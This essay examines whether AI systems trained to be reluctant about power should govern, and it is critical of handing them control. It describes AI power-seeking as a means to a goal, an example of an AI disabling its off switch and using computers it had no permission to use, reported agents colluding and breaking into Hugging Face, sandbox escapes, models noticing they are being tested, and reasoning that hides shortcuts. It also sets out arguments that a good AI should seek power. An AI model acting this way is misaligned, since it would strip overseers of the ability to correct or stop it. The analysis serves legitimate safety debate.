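Large assemblies protect well against a few bad members, but they can magnify a bias that all the members share. Suppose each of 101 people is equally likely to vote yes or no. If a one-sided briefing raises each person's chance of voting yes to 55%, and they decide independently, yes wins 84% of the time. With 301 members, it wins 96% of the time. An organizer who wants a particular result therefore needs to shift each member only slightly.

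Supporters of assemblies often say the members can speak for the public because they resemble it. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* connects this to what the political theorist Hanna Pitkin called descriptive representation, in which people who resemble us in some important way represent us. But members who have spent six weekends with the same advisers may resemble the public less than they did at first. That is an improvement if they have learned something true, but people who weren't there can't easily tell whether the members learned something or were manipulated, and they may have no way to vote the members out.

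Organizers can reduce the danger by letting opposing sides choose experts, publishing all the evidence and allowing members to call their own witnesses. They could also draw the experts by lot from a list of qualified people, much as Athens drew the attendant who handled the jurors' tickets, but someone would still have to decide who goes on the list. Many of the people who know most about the newest AI systems work, or used to work, for the companies that built them.

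Landemore's online stages would make the companies' influence more direct, because their AI models would summarize what people said and chair the discussions. She cites an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, which found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. Using several models and recording where they disagree would help, but she points out that a few companies would still control all of them.

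## Should power go to an AI system that does not want it?

Nobody can train a politician to be indifferent to power, but a company can try to train an AI system that way. If the people least eager to rule make the best rulers, a capable system with no wish to rule looks better than any human candidate. The argument has four steps:

1. Power should go to whoever wants it least.
2. Developers can build an AI system that doesn't want power.
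3. Such a system could govern more competently than people can.
4. People should therefore put it in charge.

The third step would remove the common objection that reluctant rulers do the job badly, as Celestine V did. An AI system might do every part of a job carefully without caring whether it kept the job.

The first step is weaker for machines than for people because it depends on what reluctance reveals about someone's other qualities. In the imaginary town of 1,000, citizens who didn't seek office were safer choices because abusers were more likely to seek it. Suppose the town trained an abuser never to ask for office. They would now count as a non-seeker but would be as dangerous in office as before. Developers who train a system not to ask for power may be doing the same thing. The system's reluctance is evidence that this part of the training worked, but not that the system is fair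 or kind. Plato's philosophers were reluctant to rule because they loved something else more, but a system trained to be reluctant need not love anything else more.

The last step has a different problem. The most attractive kind of reluctant system is a corrigible one, which lets people correct it or switch it off. A handover means deliberately giving AI systems final authority over human affairs, so people could no longer overrule them. A corrigible system would therefore lose the feature that made it seem safe.

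### Power as a means

A system with no taste for power may still seek it as a means to another goal. Researchers call this instrumental power-seeking. Let *G* be the value the system places on a result, *p* its chance of getting that result with the power it has, and *p*⁺ its chance with more power. Let *c* be the weight its training has given to not taking power. A system that simply compares costs and benefits will take the power if

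(*p*⁺ − *p*) × *G* > *c*

The formula has no term for enjoying control. Suppose a system is designing a malaria vaccine and has a 60% chance of success, which would rise to 90% if it used computers it has no permission to use. If *c* is 10, it will use them whenever it values the vaccine at more than about 33. It has a motive to avoid shutdown for the same reason. A 20% risk that someone will switch it off too early cuts its chance of success from 60% to 48%, so it gains 12 percentage points by disabling the switch. Both motives grow with the importance of the goal, so a fixed amount of reluctance that is enough for minor goals may not be enough for important ones.

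Real systems don't attach one number to each goal, and training might produce a firm refusal that a system never weighs against anything else. But something like this seems to have happened in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They gained control of other people's computers but showed no sign of wanting that control for its own sake.

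The measles campaigner also seeks power as a means to an end, but cares about many other things, such as not jailing opponents. Other people can also stop a minister who goes too far. A very capable AI system might have no other values to restrain it, and people might be unable to stop it.

Some researchers would therefore give AI systems only goals of limited scope. A system booking a train ticket gains almost nothing from extra power, because it will probably succeed anyway, whereas a system maximizing profit can always use more. But limited tasks can add up to an unlimited one. If one system writes a plan for maximizing profit and another carries out whatever the plan contains, together they will pursue profit without limit, although each has only a limited task. Limiting the scope of goals also does little to support the case for an AI ruler, because governing a society is one of the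 least limited jobs.

### What developers ask for

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to use its power with restraint, to refuse power it shouldn't have, and to cooperate when people oversee its power or take it back. Claude must not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Past tyrants needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such orders, as some of those people did. Claude may object to other instructions and decline to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist shutdown to get its way.

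Anthropic argues that AI systems shouldn't be allowed to override people yet, because people can't check the systems' values well enough. The company also warns that giving AI systems some forms of power could become impossible to reverse, and it wants to avoid doing so for now.

Microsoft puts more emphasis on obedience. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), its draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must allow itself to be shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In the vaccine example, it would have to accept a 60% chance of success. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when the draft was published. It planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

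Both companies treat reluctance as a reason to trust an AI system with limited power that people can take back, not as a qualification for ruling.

Rules of this kind are also easier for developers to get right than a complete morality. Suppose a company trains a model never to write erotica, and a far more capable successor concludes that sexuality is wrong and tries to remove it from humans. If the system doesn't interfere with its own correction, people have a chance to notice the mistake and fix it. Not interfering is fairly easy to specify, because a system that does nothing satisfies the rule. Limits on influence are harder to specify, because it is hard to say exactly where good advice becomes manipulation. A superintelligent adviser could leave its off switch alone but talk everyone out of using it.

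### Is the reluctance real?

Developers test their models for restraint by tempting them. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other computers. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is a big improvement, but a ruler would face temptation often. A system that gave in 3.1% of the time, independently on each occasion, would have about a 79% chance of giving in at least once in 50 temptations.

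The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A system that suspects a test may still behave the same way outside one, but its good behavior in the test is weaker evidence that it will. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 systems out of 100 would seize power if they could get away with it, and that the other 90 pass a test 98% of the time. If the dangerous systems can't recognize the test and pass only 20% of the time, about 2% of the systems that pass are dangerous. If they usually recognize it and pass 95% of the time, almost 10% of the systems that pass are dangerous, which is close to the share before testing, so the developers have learned very little.

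Feigned reluctance is hard to detect, but developers have some advantages over anyone judging a politician. They can put the same system through thousands of situations and read the reasoning it writes before it acts. But training can make this evidence unreliable. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Punishing a model for writing about power might likewise teach it to stop mentioning power.

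Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Such results are useful for deciding whether to let a model work on a company's computers. They provide much less support for letting it govern a country, because no developer can offer a model real and permanent power to see whether it refuses.

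### Power over the disposition

The people who train an AI system can change its character much faster and more thoroughly than a king's advisers can change his. They decide which requests for power it refuses, whose corrections it accepts and which orders it treats as legitimate. If such a system governed, the ability to retrain it would be one of the most valuable forms of power in the world.

| Who can retrain the system | Who has final authority | Main danger |
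|---|---|---|
| The company that built it | The company | Its leaders rule through a machine that seems impartial |
| A public body | That body | People who want power compete to control it |
| Nobody | The system | Nobody can correct a mistake in its values |

A company could train a system to be modest and likable, encourage the public to put it in charge, and secretly keep the means to change its instructions. Anyone who stole those means would have the same power. In either case, ambitious people would give the orders while the public thought it had a ruler with no ambitions.

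Some people would rather have an AI system with good values of its own than one that obeys. They fear that the owners of obedient systems would no longer need other people as workers or soldiers, and that everyone else would then depend on the owners' charity.

But a system with its own values would have to handle moral questions that people haven't settled, and developers don't know how to make it good at this. An obedient system would leave those questions to people, who have at least made some progress on them before. The two designs may be less different than they look, though, because an obedient system would also need some good values. Unless it understood what manipulation was and cared about avoiding it, it could help its owner adopt one strange belief after another.

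### The case for handover

Some people think humanity should hand over control once it has a good enough system. Scott Alexander, an influential blogger, discusses several versions of this idea in *Against Against Handover* (2026). Teslo writes in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that Alexander seems to prefer the version titled "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

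The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes a detailed case for giving AI systems most high-stakes decisions. Evolution made people only moderately virtuous, while developers can aim for virtue directly. AI systems could also be much more intelligent, and could decide quickly enough to deal with very rapid technological change. Before a handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants:

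- strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming
- skill at philosophy and an interest in finding moral truth
- willingness to change their values for good reasons
- stable preferences the rest of the time
- intelligence equal to the decisions they would make
- a record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company.

Reluctance is not on this list, and the third condition might undermine it, because a system that keeps rethinking its values could conclude that its developers were wrong to make it refuse power.

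The case also relies on pessimism about human government. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without such guidance would have less than a tenth of that. As an illustration, these worlds could be worth 100, 10 and 1. If a successful handover leads to the best world and a failed one is worth nothing, even a 2% chance of success has an expected value of 2, which is more than the 1 people would get by staying in charge. If people could achieve 50 by staying in charge, the chance of success would have to exceed 50%. It would also have to exceed 50% if people could achieve only 1 but a failed handover was as bad as the best world is good. The argument therefore depends heavily on guesses about how good or bad each outcome would be.

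Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would have consented. Teslo also describes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want AI to rule but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and thought AI rule was better than everyone dying.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks this resignation is widespread. In a lecture he later adapted into a personal essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he argued that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines direct society. According to The Harvard Crimson (2026), he said people agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

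### Who supports it?

Mills (2026) brought the dispute to a wider public on November 25, 2026, reporting in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought people would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed sources for this, but it also quoted Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn life-critical cases over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In a 2024 essay he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

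Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared AI rule to autocracy, which he thought efficiency could not justify. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

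Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, concludes that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

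Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks explains most of the remarks Mills quotes. A robot surgeon that decides where to cut doesn't govern anybody. Deciding how to distribute a society's resources is much closer to governing, though Amodei described this as one possibility, not a plan. His public record doesn't establish that he favors handover, but a public denial is weak evidence of what he privately expects.

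The distinction may be hard to maintain over time. If people delegate one task after another, they may keep the right to overrule decisions but no longer understand them. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will understand neither finance nor politics. Governments might then have the final say on paper, while their officials approved whatever AI systems recommended.

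Rival executives quickly took the other side. According to Mills, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) complains more broadly that companies are racing to replace people with machines and that nobody voted for this.

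All these executives have a reason to reject handover in public, because it is unpopular and they lose little by rejecting it. A binding limit on their own products would be more convincing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI companies to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI would give something up if this took effect, but it requires a reliable way to measure the gap between AI and people, and someone to stop any company that exceeds the limit.

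### Is there a better plan?

Mowshowitz opposes handover but thinks every known way of living with superintelligence is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. The only other option he sees is not to build it. In *AI #197* (2026), he adds that companies that say handover isn't the plan don't necessarily have a plan.

Boaz Barak, who wants no party to have a monopoly on intelligence, has suggested one alternative, in which people would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep the trustworthy ones far enough ahead to stop the others from becoming dangerous. He thinks this will fail on the current path. As Mowshowitz reports, it would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

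Competition makes any such plan harder to keep. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" remarks that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organizations have prospered by giving more and more of themselves to machines. Suppose one bank's managers review every loan that an AI system recommends, and another bank's managers review none. If the system is usually right, the second bank will be faster and cheaper, and the first will have to cut back its reviews or lose customers, even if the managers at both banks prefer human control.

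Mowshowitz's conclusion applies to the plans proposed so far, and somebody may think of a better one. OpenAI's proposed limits already go part of the way toward not building superintelligence, since a low enough limit would rule it out. Refusing to build it requires cooperation between rivals who have so far preferred to race, but it has the advantage over handover that nobody has to know whether a machine's reluctance is sincere.

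### A duty to seek power?

Trained reluctance also faces the opposite objection, that a really good and capable AI system ought to seek power:

1. Human governments allow a great deal of avoidable death, poverty and injustice.
2. A system with a better conscience and more ability would govern better than any human alternative.
3. Anyone who can prevent great harm at an acceptable cost should do so.
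4. A good system should therefore try to gain power, and developers who train it always to refuse are making it worse.

Researchers often treat an AI system's attempts to gain power as scheming, so they would class this system as dangerous. Plato's account of good rulers supports an objection to this, because they take office to avoid the rule of someone worse. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels depict a society where benevolent machines hold political power and look after everyone. Such a society might well be better than today's world, and would certainly be better than extinction.

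The first reply is that a mistaken system could reach the same conclusion as a good one, just as confidently. Suppose that 90 of 100 systems would govern well and 10 would govern terribly. Because the good systems are modest, only 9 of them conclude that they have a duty to rule, and so do 8 of the bad ones. Of the 17 systems that then seek power, 8, or 47%, are bad. A rule that let systems take power whenever they felt a duty to would bring back adverse selection, with AI systems as the candidates. People could avoid this only if they could check the systems' judgment from outside, and in that case they could decide for themselves whether to offer power.

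Even a system that was right about its own abilities would need people's consent. Being a better doctor doesn't entitle someone to operate on an unwilling patient, and having better policies doesn't by itself entitle anyone to impose them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand most decisions to representatives, and that if AI systems can be conscious, excluding them from politics might disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. On some views, the quality of decisions also matters more than who makes them. As a compromise, people could keep control of nearby resources while AI systems decided what to do with distant parts of space.

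The comparison with representatives is weak, because voters can replace a representative at the next election. Giving votes to conscious AI systems would be fairer than putting one of them in charge, but a company that could produce a million voters in an afternoon could then win elections. The compromise over space is more promising, but people would still depend on the AI systems to honor it once those systems were much stronger than them.

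Even if the system is probably good, people have a reason to wait, because they can hand over power later but may never be able to take it back. Suppose that ten more years of human government would lose 5 units of value and a permanent mistake would lose 100. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 5 percentage points, for example because researchers learn to check AI systems' motives. The case for waiting is weaker when human government is doing great harm, or when a disaster is close and only an AI system can act fast enough. In an emergency, people could still give a system narrow powers that expire.

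A good system that refused to rule could still offer advice, publish its reasons and decline to help with atrocities, while leaving people free to ignore it. The olive tree in Jotham's fable could likewise have kept making oil and warned the other trees about the thornbush.
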